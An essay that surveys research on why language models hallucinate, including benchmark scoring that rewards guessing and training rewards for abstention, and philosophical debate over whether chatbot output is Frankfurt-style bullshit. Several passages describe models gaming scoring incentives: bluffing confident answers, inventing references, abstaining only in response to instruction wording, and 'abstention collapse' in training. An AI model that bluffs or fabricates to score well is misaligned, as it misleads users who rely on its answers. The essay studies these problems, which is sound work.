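Kalai and colleagues compare models to students. A student who doesn't know the answer guesses on a multiple-choice exam and bluffs on a written one, often with a suspiciously specific answer such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be honest. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and a blank score 0, a guess never scores lower than a blank, and even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. People learn outside school that making things up is embarrassing, though some jobs require them to speak without knowing. But developers still mostly test models with exams scored this way.

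OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows below show what each model would score per 100 questions if points were deducted for wrong answers.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
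| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

On plain accuracy, the model that is wrong three times out of four comes out ahead.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from human exams. The graders choose a threshold $t$ and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. For a model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays only if

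$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > t$$

At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 60 percent sure would average $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points by answering, so it should abstain. At 80 percent it would average $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so it should answer. Several large exams have used penalties of this kind, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

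Few AI benchmarks give models credit for saying they don't know. A mid-2025 review of ten influential ones, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than guessing. A response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

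### Do developers follow the scoreboards?

This shows what a model would do if accuracy were all that mattered to its developers. But benchmarks don't train models, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Benchmarks can affect models indirectly if developers use the scores to choose between training methods and between versions of a model. Developers surely do this to some extent, but neither version of the paper measures how much it contributes to hallucination.

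There is also evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that models are "always in 'test-taking' mode". A model always in that mode would never decline to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the SimpleQA questions, although this lowered its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests in the biomedical reference test. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the open model Gemma 27B stopped answering when its confidence fell below about 39 percent, without being given a threshold. By the formula above, it behaved as if wrong answers carried a lenient penalty of about 0.6 points.

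Developers can also penalise errors in training whatever the public leaderboards do. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and their diagnosis puts much of the burden on the field's shared benchmarks and less on the companies' own choice of rewards. Those rewards can favour bluffing too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the models which developers use as judges tend to prefer longer answers, even when these contain errors, and sometimes grade a fluent fabrication as correct. (What training on human preferences does to truthfulness is a further question, with its own experiments.)

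### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues want graders to state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. In the Nature paper they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. To reduce hallucination, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

Under ordinary grading the method lowered every model's accuracy, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 42 for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the method raised every model's score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

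Most of this benefit comes from having a penalty at all. When the team applied the same penalty without telling the models, the method still helped all four. Stating the penalty also lets one model behave differently under different rules, so a cautious model need not score poorly on a test of knowledge. When the team told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, above o4-mini's 20.2 percent.

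The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the agreement check and would have done better to abstain on every question.

Changing the threshold seems to have little effect on how often smaller models abstain. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, raising the threshold also made the models abstain slightly less often.

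Abstention had little room to rise above 91 percent, but Moon found that four other models, which abstained on only 38 to 66 percent of questions, responded hardly any more. The 12 versions also barely adjusted when Moon stated the probability that their answer was correct, so a lack of self-knowledge can't fully explain this. They were responding to the wording of the instruction, and readers of a benchmark that reported only how often they abstained would have mistaken this for caution.

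Another approach is to have a separate rule, rather than the model, decide whether to give an answer. Moon used a rule that released an answer only when the model's own estimate of the probability that it was correct, adjusted using questions with known answers, exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly did better than the "I abstain" line because it released 46 percent of the answers, compared with 7 percent. But its performance depended on the questions used for the adjustment. When Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, with a threshold of 0.75, the rule did worse than never answering.

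### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can also put the penalty into the training reward. A common training method generates several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If only right answers earn a point, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a group containing only those two reinforces neither. In any group with a right answer, "I don't know" scores below average, so training can reduce abstention but never increase it. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that this reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero. When the researchers gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, the model kept abstaining at a meaningful rate. This is better evidence for the incentive argument than the survey of benchmarks, because the researchers changed the reward and observed the result.

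The same three-way reward can make a model abstain too often, a problem *KARL* (2026) describes as "abstention collapse". When a model is weak, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining repeatedly earns the highest reward, and the model stops attempting questions it might have learned to answer. *KARL* therefore proposes a reward that depends on what the model knows. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies the reward for "I don't know" and finds that moderate values can cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

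*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward of 1 point for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. By the threshold formula, a model trained this way should answer only if it is certain, but the small model Qwen3-8B kept answering and abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and from 49.4 to 60.9 percent on the science benchmark GPQA. According to the researchers, training makes the smallest change in behaviour that earns the reward, which is to keep the confident answers and drop the doubtful ones.

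Training a model to adjust its caution to a stated threshold is harder. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, another small open model, on questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1 percent, but when Moon put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 93 percent. A second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better with the same training. At 0.75, a threshold not used in its training, it scored better than it would have by never answering.

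## What is bullshit, and is it still bullshit when everyone expects it?

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff on written exams, which most people would call bullshitting. Harry Frankfurt gave philosophers a theory of bullshit in a 1986 essay, which Princeton University Press republished as a book in 2005. Philosophers still disagree about what makes something bullshit, and their definitions differ most in cases where everyone involved knows what the speaker or writer is doing.

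### Liars and bullshitters

In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt (2005) explains bullshit by contrasting it with lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth. Someone who lies about how much money is in their pocket must have a belief about the real amount and choose a false figure that fits what else the listener knows. A bullshitter picks statements to suit a purpose and doesn't care whether they are true. This gives the bullshitter more freedom, because a liar has to fit a particular falsehood into the surrounding facts, while a bullshitter can make up the surroundings too.

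Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made. Bullshit can also be carefully crafted. Frankfurt's clearest examples include advertising and public relations, where skilled people use market research and psychological testing to choose every word for its effect on the audience.

Another of his examples is a Fourth of July orator who praises a "great and blessed country" and its divinely guided founders. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and is not trying to deceive anyone about American history.

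Frankfurt concludes that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because someone who keeps making assertions without regard to the facts may lose the habit of paying attention to them. A liar keeps that habit by responding to the facts in order to hide them.

### Indifference or pretence?

Frankfurt describes the essence of bullshit in two ways that don't cover the same cases. He first identifies it as "indifference to how things really are", which requires only that the speaker lack concern for truth. Later he writes that the bullshitter's one indispensable feature is that he "misrepresents what he is up to". This requires the speaker to try to deceive the audience, if not about the subject, then about what kind of talk it is.

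Frankfurt's main illustration of indifference doesn't seem to involve such deception. Fania Pascal, who taught Ludwig Wittgenstein Russian in the 1930s, was recovering from having her tonsils out when he visited. She told him she felt "just like a dog that has been run over". Wittgenstein was disgusted, and answered that she didn't know what such a dog felt like. Frankfurt doubts that it happened quite like this and finds the reaction absurdly intolerant, but he uses the story to isolate the fault Wittgenstein thought he had found. Pascal gave a description more specific than anything she knew, without trying to get it right. She wasn't lying, since she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a careless mistake.

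Hicks, Humphries and Slater point out that it is hard to believe she also meant to mislead Wittgenstein about her knowledge of dogs. Practical Ethics' *The Weaponization of Bullshit* (2022) even argues that the bullshitter in the story is Wittgenstein.

The orator raises the opposite problem, because he may believe everything he says. Kenyon and Saul, in *Bald-Faced Bullshit and Authoritarian Political Speech*, note that very many Americans do believe such things. Frankfurt shows only that the orator doesn't care what his audience thinks about the founders, and the orator could still care whether his speech is true.

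Hicks and colleagues deal with the tension by dividing bullshit into two kinds. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.

Frankfurt's discussion of Pascal also suggests a condition between the two. Under it, the speaker must present the words as a factual statement but need not intend to hide anything. Frankfurt writes that Wittgenstein took Pascal to be engaged in an activity in which the difference between true and false is crucial. This condition would explain why Wittgenstein, who took her remark literally, thought it was bullshit, when almost anyone else would have heard a figure of speech. Frankfurt never gives it as his definition, but it fits more of his examples than either condition he states.

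### Three rival accounts

In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen defines bullshit by the text rather than the speaker's state of mind. Bullshit in his sense is unclear text that nobody can make clear, and even a sincere author can produce it. He found that Frankfurt's account fit poorly with the obscure academic writing that concerned him, and he came to think that they were describing two kinds of bullshit. Good poetry is a problem for Cohen's definition because it may also be impossible to clarify. He exempted text that is valuably suggestive, but had to admit that some academic bullshit is suggestive too. According to a review in Prospect, Frankfurt replied by asking what counts as clear. Cohen's definition also leaves out plain fabrication, since a reference to an article that doesn't exist is perfectly clear.

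Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, credit Frankfurt with noticing an indifference to truth and falsity, which they call "alethic indifference". Their own account, first set out in 2017, concerns indifference to inquiry, the shared project of building up true information about the world. A conversation usually has some question under discussion, and a bullshitter doesn't care whether a remark brings anyone closer to answering it. This covers people who badly want their statement to be true but ignore the evidence. Kenyon and Saul give the example of Donald Trump, who responded when meteorologists contradicted his tweets about a hurricane's path by producing an official map that someone had visibly altered with a marker pen to match them. On Stokke and Fallis's account, a lie can also be bullshit, but most lies are not, because most liars care whether their answer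 to the question is false.

*Bullshit activities* (Easwaran, 2023) extends the idea from statements to other acts. People who make a promise normally intend the hearer to rely on it, and they are sincere if they mean to keep it. Warnings, questions and citations also have characteristic intentions, and most have an attitude that makes them sincere. An act is bullshit if the person lacks the characteristic intention, or has neither the sincere attitude nor its opposite. People who click "Yes" on a software licence without reading it have promised to follow terms that they intend neither to keep nor to break. The owner of a Californian business who posts a cancer warning only because the law requires it does not intend anyone to take care. Authors who cite a paper only to please a referee do not intend to direct readers to it. By this standard, the doctor who knows that the article on bell-ringers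 doesn't exist, but keeps it just to fill a box on a form, is bullshitting too.

Easwaran does not treat bullshit as always bad. Since 2018, California's warning signs have had to name the chemicals involved, and some people now find the signs useful, whatever the owner's motive for posting them.

The bluffing student is a hard case for Frankfurt. Easwaran notes, following the philosopher Thomas Carson, that the student cares a great deal whether the answer is right, because the mark depends on it. Easwaran still counts the answer as bullshit, since the student has no belief about whether it is true.

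Examples alone will probably not decide between these accounts, because philosophers disagree about the examples. Briciu mentions evasive answers, some of which Carson counts as bullshit, though other philosophers have different intuitions. Cova, in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, describes cases of "truth-tracking bullshit" and argues that no account based on the process behind the words can cover them. If he is right, replacing indifference to truth with indifference to inquiry will not be enough to cover these cases.

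### When everyone knows

In a bull session, as Frankfurt describes it, people talk about religion, politics or sex and try out opinions to see how it feels to voice them and how others react. Everyone understands that a remark may not be what the speaker believes. This is like bullshit, because a concern for truth doesn't fully constrain what people say. But Frankfurt holds that it is not bullshit, because nobody pretends that remarks reflect beliefs in the usual way.

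Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that advertising undermines this requirement of pretence. Their example, which Frankfurt himself used in 2002, is the message in Marlboro advertisements that smokers are as brave as cowboys. People expect advertisers to say misleading things, and it would be odd to suggest that these advertisers were pretending to believe the message. Yet Frankfurt counts advertising among the classic examples of bullshit. Hicks and colleagues conclude that bullshit doesn't require an intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's agenda.

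The example counts against Frankfurt's positive condition, but it doesn't show that bull sessions are bullshit. Viewers predict that advertisers will mislead them, but they have not agreed to treat the claims as experiments, and someone who knows that a salesman exaggerates may still not know which of his claims are exaggerated. Participants in a bull session share an understanding that changes how they take each other's words. The definition of soft bullshit doesn't include this difference. Taken literally, it even covers jokes, since someone telling a joke usually doesn't care whether the story is true.

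Kenyon and Saul also reject the requirement of concealment, but they define bullshitting as making assertions without caring whether an audience can learn anything true from them. An honest speaker tries to give the audience a true belief, a deceiver tries to prevent that, and a bullshitter tries to do neither. Bullshit is bald-faced when the speaker makes no effort to hide this indifference.

Boris Johnson gave a strange example in June 2019, while campaigning to become prime minister. Asked how he relaxed, he told an interviewer that he made model buses out of old wine crates and painted happy passengers on them. Hardly anyone believed him, and he didn't seem to mind. Kenyon and Saul also include bald-faced lies, such as a student's denial of plagiarism to a dean who already knows the truth but punishes only those who confess. The student knows the denial is false and isn't trying to change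 the dean's mind.

The same sentence can be bullshit towards one audience and a deception towards another. In talks with Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, Trump complained that the United States had a trade deficit with Canada. He later told donors in Missouri that he had made the claim up on the spot, and he repeated it six years later, as Kenyon (2025), in *Tim Kenyon discusses Trump's false claims about Canada*, recounts. Trudeau's advisers would have told him the real figures, so Kenyon and Saul doubt that Trump hoped to convince him. Trump's supporters were another matter, and he may well have wanted them to believe it. (Kenyon and Saul call the claim a lie at this point, although by their own account Trump had no idea whether it was true.)

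Someone may bullshit openly on purpose, to show an audience that it isn't worth the effort of deceiving. Onlookers who dislike that audience may enjoy this. Frankfurt's positive condition excludes such cases by definition, which is a good reason to doubt the condition.

Easwaran gives a friendlier example, in which two old college roommates run into each other in the street and one says "let us meet up in the next few weeks". Both know that it won't happen, so neither is deceived. Easwaran still counts the remark as bullshit because it has the form of a promise but the speaker doesn't intend to keep it.

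Bullshit of this sort can become a convention if people repeat it long enough. Easwaran suggests that "how are you doing?" began as a real question, became one that people asked without caring about the answer, and finally turned into a greeting. Someone who uses it as a greeting today is not bullshitting, because that is now its purpose. Bull sessions fit this pattern. If their purpose is to try out opinions, a person who tries one out is doing what the occasion calls for. Easwaran gives no test for when a habit has become a convention, and a newcomer to English may still hear "how are you doing?" as an insincere question.

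The table applies each account to a speaker who doesn't care whether the text is true, with one column for each sense of "expected". None of the philosophers discusses all three situations, so several verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | Still bullshit if people predict it? | Still bullshit if a rule requires it? | Still bullshit if nobody takes it literally? |
|---|---|---|---|
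| Frankfurt, with the positive condition | Yes, if the speaker still tries to hide the indifference | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Hicks and colleagues (soft bullshit) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the letter of the definition |
| Cohen | Only if nobody can make it clear | Only if nobody can make it clear | Only if nobody can make it clear |
| Stokke and Fallis | Yes, if the speaker doesn't care about answering the question | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not, if nobody is inquiring into anything |
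| Kenyon and Saul | Yes, if the speaker doesn't care what the audience learns | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not, because it is not an assertion |
| Easwaran | Yes | Yes, if the rule is the only motive | No, once the words have a new conventional use |

Expecting bullshit makes little difference to whether it counts as bullshit, because a listener's low expectations don't change what the speaker is doing. Expectations matter only under Frankfurt's stricter condition, which requires the speaker to try to hide their indifference to the truth, and even then the attempt doesn't have to succeed.

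Requiring a text doesn't change whether most of the definitions count it as bullshit either, but it does give people a motive to write without caring whether the text is true. Frankfurt touches on this in his remarks on "bull", a British word for pointless military routine and red tape. Such tasks are disconnected from the purpose that is supposed to justify them, much as bullshit is disconnected from truth. A report that someone writes only to comply with a rule can be bull in this sense even if every sentence is accurate.

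On most of these accounts, the speaker is excused only if people take the words differently, and disbelief alone doesn't change how they take them. Nobody believed Johnson's story about the buses, but he offered it as a literal answer to a literal question. Official statements and lists of references are also meant literally, however much readers have learned to distrust them.

### Why do people forgive bullshit more easily than lies?

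Frankfurt observes that people tend to turn away from bullshit with an irritated shrug, while lies often make them feel violated. He leaves the explanation "as an exercise for the reader". The observation seems right, though he offers no evidence for it. If he is right that bullshit is a greater enemy of truth than lies are, people react more strongly to the less serious of the two.

People may excuse bullshit more readily than lies because, as Frankfurt suggests, they are less inclined to take it as a personal affront. A liar tries to keep a particular listener from learning something they would want to know, while a bullshitter has no such aim. This explains why the two feel different, but not why people should excuse bullshit that does harm. Someone who buys a bad car because of a salesman's patter is no better off if the salesman never checked whether it was true than if he lied. Bald-faced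 bullshit can also be a very personal affront, since the speaker sometimes intends only to show contempt for the listener.

Kotzee describes an account of assertion in which people who tell each other the truth are doing each other a favour, and lying is a wrong comparable to breaking a promise. Perhaps the bullshitter merely fails to do the favour, and people resent that less than a broken promise. But a speaker who presents a guess as knowledge invites the same trust as a liar. Kenyon and Saul say Trump was not lying when he called hydroxychloroquine a miracle cure for COVID-19, because he probably had no belief about whether it worked, but anyone who trusted him still got bad medical advice.

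Kenyon and Saul's own solution is that bullshit often gives the audience something in place of the truth, such as amusement or a chance to admire the speaker's nerve. They think this helped both Trump and Johnson, whom the public first knew as entertainers. Their account is convincing for those two careers, but it doesn't explain why people also tolerate dull bullshit, such as a cancer warning at Disneyland. It also doesn't distinguish bullshit from lying, since an audience can enjoy a bold lie just as much.

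People may also be lenient because they think they can see through bullshit. Frankfurt says at the start of his book that most people are confident they can recognise it. Someone who doesn't feel fooled has less to resent. That confidence may be misplaced. Kenyon and Saul cite a survey from April 2021 in which 66 percent of Republicans said they trusted Trump for medical advice about the pandemic, although some of those answers may have expressed loyalty more than belief.

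Finally, people may forgive bullshit because they produce it and ask for it themselves. Frankfurt writes that everyone contributes a share, and that bullshit is unavoidable when someone has to talk about things they don't understand. Neither point fully explains why people forgive bullshit more readily than lies, because by his account everyone also lies from time to time, and pressure to speak produces lies too. The dean who punishes only those who confess, for example, gives people a reason to lie. But people who demand a text whether or not the writer has anything true to put in it are partly to blame for what they get. A funder who insists on three references from every applicant can't complain much about a padded list. A reviewer who relies on that list has every right to be angry, because they had no part in the demand.

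## Does a language model bullshit?

Frankfurt wrote about people, who can care about the truth even when they don't, but a program may not be able to care about anything. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that a program can still bullshit. Much of the later debate consists of replies to them.

### The argument for soft bullshit

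Hicks and colleagues are most confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, the kind that requires indifference to truth but no intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's agenda. Their argument has five steps:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to whether its output is true.
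4. If it has some, they reflect what its developers built it to do, which is to write text that people can't tell from human writing. It then aims to be convincing rather than accurate, so it is again indifferent.
5. In both cases, its output is bullshit.

A chatbot could be bullshitting even if its text is often true. Hicks and colleagues accept that imitating people might make a chatbot more accurate than chance, if people are more accurate than chance. But human bullshitters also say many true things, because truth helps to convince an audience, and they don't care which of their statements are true.

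The fourth step depends on how developers trained models when the paper appeared. Hicks and colleagues describe a program that learns to predict the next word of text from the internet and gets feedback on whether it was right. In Scientific American, they also mention human trainers who judge whether the output is sensible speech. Neither description includes a reward for getting the facts right. Developers now train many models on problems whose answers a program can check, and in experiments, penalizing wrong answers has changed how small models behave.

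Hicks and colleagues knew that OpenAI planned to train models to reason step by step. They doubted that this would completely solve the problem, and added that the result might be "some broader form of AI" rather than a language model. OpenAI and its competitors have since built such models and sell them as chatbots. The claim that developers aim only for convincing text therefore needs a new defence before it applies to a current assistant. The claim about a program with no intentions doesn't depend on how the program is trained.

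### Rocks, books and departure boards

A program with no intentions is indifferent to truth only in the trivial sense that a rock is. Hicks and colleagues agree that calling a rock a bullshitter would be absurd, and that a book can contain bullshit without being a bullshitter. They argue that ChatGPT differs from both because it produces text itself and seems to make statements independently of its users and designers. Its design also makes attempts at bullshit effective, which is not true of a pen or a dictionary.

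This reply excludes rocks and books, but it may not exclude the departure board at a railway station. The board generates sentences such as "The 10.15 to Leeds is delayed" without anyone typing them. It has no intentions, so by the third step it is indifferent to whether the train is late. Yet nobody would conclude that all its announcements, including the correct ones, are bullshit.

The natural answer is that the railway installed the board to inform passengers and connected it to a system that follows the trains. This answer relies on the board's purpose, which makes its lack of intentions irrelevant. If the board's purpose shows that it does not bullshit, then ChatGPT's purpose must also decide whether ChatGPT does. The argument by cases then adds little, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether developers build models to be convincing rather than accurate.

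### The user, the machine and hard bullshit

Hicks and colleagues also consider whether the real bullshitter is the user. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT may not care whether it is true but wants the grader to believe it. On this view, the program is a "bullshit machine". They think this is right but incomplete. A person can also bullshit with a pen, but the pen adds no content, whereas the student may have typed one line and left the rest to the program. They compare the program to a thesaurus that a student uses to fill an essay with impressive words, which makes the essay bullshit even though the thesaurus is not a bullshitter. They suggest that ChatGPT falls somewhere between a pen and a person who bullshits.

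This fits the lazy student better than it fits other users. Hicks and colleagues argue that a student who cared about accuracy would not use a program notorious for making up sources. But a doctor who asks for three references on bell-ringers and then looks up every DOI does care about accuracy, and uses the program anyway. A doctor who trusts the list without checking it is mistaken rather than indifferent to accuracy. If the list is bullshit in these cases, it must be because of the program or the people who made it.

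Hicks and colleagues argue more tentatively that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit, which requires something like an intention to mislead. Their first argument is based on the program's function. Developers refined the program through a process much like artificial selection, and some philosophers of mind think selection can give a thing goals, or something close to them. The developers selected for imitation of human speech. On this view, the program's goal is to pass for a normal conversation partner with beliefs and an agenda, which misleads people about what it is doing.

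Hicks and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps to predict what it will do. They argue that we will predict ChatGPT's behavior badly if we assume it wants to tell the truth, and better if we assume it has a bullshitter's aims. They admit that both arguments rest on controversial views about the mind, but add that even if the program intends nothing, someone involved is trying to deceive the reader.

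If selecting for human-like text gives a model the goal of seeming human, then selecting for correct answers gives it the goal of answering correctly. The intentional stance also gives mixed results with newer models. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests for a reference and invented about one in five of the references it did supply. One would hardly expect a bluffer to decline so often, or a careful scholar to invent references. A doctor who opens a chatbot also knows that it is a program, so nobody in that exchange seems to be trying to hide the fact, whereas someone marking a student's essay may not know that a program wrote it.

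### Can a program say anything?

In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) broadly agrees with Hicks and colleagues but doubts that a program without intentions is a speaker. On the standard view, people say something only if they have the right kind of intention. Stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi" without anyone having said anything. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it says nothing, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. This is a serious problem for the third step, because the assumption that ChatGPT has no intentions, which makes its indifference trivial, also implies that it isn't a speaker.

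Fisher still sees some use in the comparison with bullshit. Unlike the wind, a chatbot gives replies that play the same part in a conversation as a person's, as its developers intended. Fisher therefore proposes a definition of "mindless bullshitting" that doesn't mention mental states. A system does it when it answers a factual question with a statement it has not assessed for truth.

Whether a model bullshits then depends on how developers set it up. A model that only predicts the next word does so by default. A model doesn't bullshit if its system checks a draft against other sources before the user sees it, retrieves the answer from a document, or passes a calculation to a program such as Wolfram Alpha. The answer may still be wrong and the sources may be poor, but Fisher points out that people who rely on bad evidence are mistaken rather than bullshitting.

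In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. The five-paragraph reply placed the accident in the summer of 1992 and described Major emerging soaked, with a good-natured smile. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. One attempt on each occasion is weak evidence for that, because ChatGPT's choice of words is partly random. Developers may instead have trained it to doubt such questions.

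Fisher's definition gives a sensible verdict on the departure board, whose announcements depend on information about the trains. It is less clear what counts as a language model assessing a statement. Hicks and colleagues argue that a model writes a database query the same way it writes everything else, and uses the results to make its reply more convincing. They therefore think retrieval adds no concern for truth, while under Fisher's definition it can end the bullshitting. When Rao and colleagues got better results from models by giving them a tool for testing web addresses, the models were bullshitting less by Fisher's definition, but as much as before in the view of Hicks and colleagues.

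The definition also leads to some odd results. A model that correctly names Paris as the capital of France from memory, without any check, is bullshitting. One that finds a bixonimania preprint through a search and repeats it is not. People name capitals without checking too, and nobody calls it bullshit, because their memory already depends on what they learned about the world. (Experiments can test whether anything similar holds for what a model has stored.)

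Fisher's definition covers only prompts that seek facts, which Fisher contrasts with requests for fiction. Much expected text answers neither kind of prompt. A manager who asks for two paragraphs on the company's commitment to safety may not want to learn anything, but readers will take the result as a statement of fact. Such text is much like the speech of Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) takes the point about intentions further, arguing that words have literal meaning only if someone has certain intentions, which a language model can't plausibly have. If they are right, the doctor's third reference has no literal meaning and so can't be false. Hicks and colleagues anticipate this worry and reply that people can still talk about the output as if it made claims. That seems enough for practical purposes,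 since the doctor will read the line as a claim that the article exists and may act on it.

### Judging the text instead of the process

Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit, but they want to identify it by faults in the text rather than by the process that produced it. In his July 2026 talk *Output first*, Wyatt sets out their three reasons and develops his own account.

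Their first reason is that some models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Hicks and colleagues could reply that a model can track the truth without caring about it. A salesman, for example, may tell customers true things only because they sell, and would switch to falsehoods if those sold better.

A model that learned from human approval could resemble the salesman, because raters rewarded the answers they preferred, whether or not those answers were true. A model that learned from problems with checkable answers differs because it got no reward for a convincing wrong answer. Developers use both methods on the same model, so it may be indifferent to truth in one kind of task and not in another, which is more complicated than either side's description.

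Gunkel and Coghlan's second reason concerns anthropomorphism, attributing human qualities to things that lack them. Human bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, but they could. It is doubtful whether a language model could care about anything, so comparing the two treats the model as more human than it may be. Hicks and colleagues make the same complaint about "hallucination". In Scientific American, they warn of people's tendency to see human traits in a program, called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot. They think the term "bullshit machine" reduces this risk.

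The word "machine" probably accounts for most of that. "Indifferent" is a word for people, and the Scientific American article also refers to what ChatGPT is "trying" to do. But according to Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan defend metaphorical language and consider "hallucination" and "confabulation" more apt than Frankfurt's kind of bullshit. Those words come from human psychology too, so the charge of anthropomorphism removes an advantage that Hicks and colleagues claimed for "bullshit" but doesn't favor the alternatives.

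The third reason is that an account of bullshit should count only some of a model's output as bullshit. In one of Wyatt's two cases, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper as a strict referee would and finds real flaws that its author had missed. People would naturally call the list bullshit but not the review, whereas Hicks and colleagues have to apply the word to both.

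Frankfurt would not see this as a defect, since on his account a true statement can be bullshit. The two approaches are also useful at different times. Knowing that the process is careless gives a reader a reason to check the list. The text can be judged only after someone has searched for the five articles and found none, and by then the reader has little need for the judgment.

Wyatt builds on Cova's definition, under which a statement is bullshit if it seems to contribute something interesting to an inquiry but would turn out much less interesting if a minimally competent person looked closely. In one of Cova's examples, a tourist in Nice asks a waiter about a dish of sardines in oil, and the waiter calls it the "Prince of the Seas" in a sauce of Provençal fruits. This description does track the truth, because an experienced diner could guess what it means. In Wyatt's simpler version,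 a statement is bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

Wyatt's account works well for clichéd text. If a model fills a page with accurate platitudes that tell the reader nothing, Wyatt can call the page bullshit without asking what went on in the model. But his definition also covers honest mistakes. Suppose a librarian checks the catalogue carefully but sends a reader to the wrong shelf because the catalogue is out of date. The answer furthers none of the reader's aims, so the definition counts it as bullshit, though most people would call it an error.

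Wyatt defines bullshitting separately, as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. A model that invents one reference in three therefore produces some bullshit but may not be bullshitting. For Wyatt, whether a model is bullshitting also depends on the context. A model trained only on recent medical articles and made to answer every question will tend to produce bullshit when asked when Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born. A model with a large collection of texts on early American history, trained to answer only when it has the information, will not. This account fits the evidence better than a single verdict on all language models does, because the rate of invented sources varies widely with the model and the subject.

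### What is a language model for?

Routledge (2025) says in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan either don't answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms or do so only in part. He summarises his own objections in a Times Higher Education article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025).

Routledge argues that chatbots don't bullshit because they have no motive that threatens the truth. Frankfurt's bullshitter pursues an ulterior aim without regard for truth, which is why bullshit threatens institutions that depend on respect for truth. People who rehearse a play or sing a song are also indifferent to whether their words are true, but they aren't bullshitting.

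The actors and singers are good counterexamples to the definition of soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. Hicks and colleagues could exclude them by requiring that the words sound like factual statements, as a chatbot's answers usually do. Routledge's point is stronger against hard bullshit, but the motive could be the company's rather than the program's. A company that earns money when people like its chatbot's answers has a reason to prefer pleasing answers to true ones, even if it also has reasons to want true ones.

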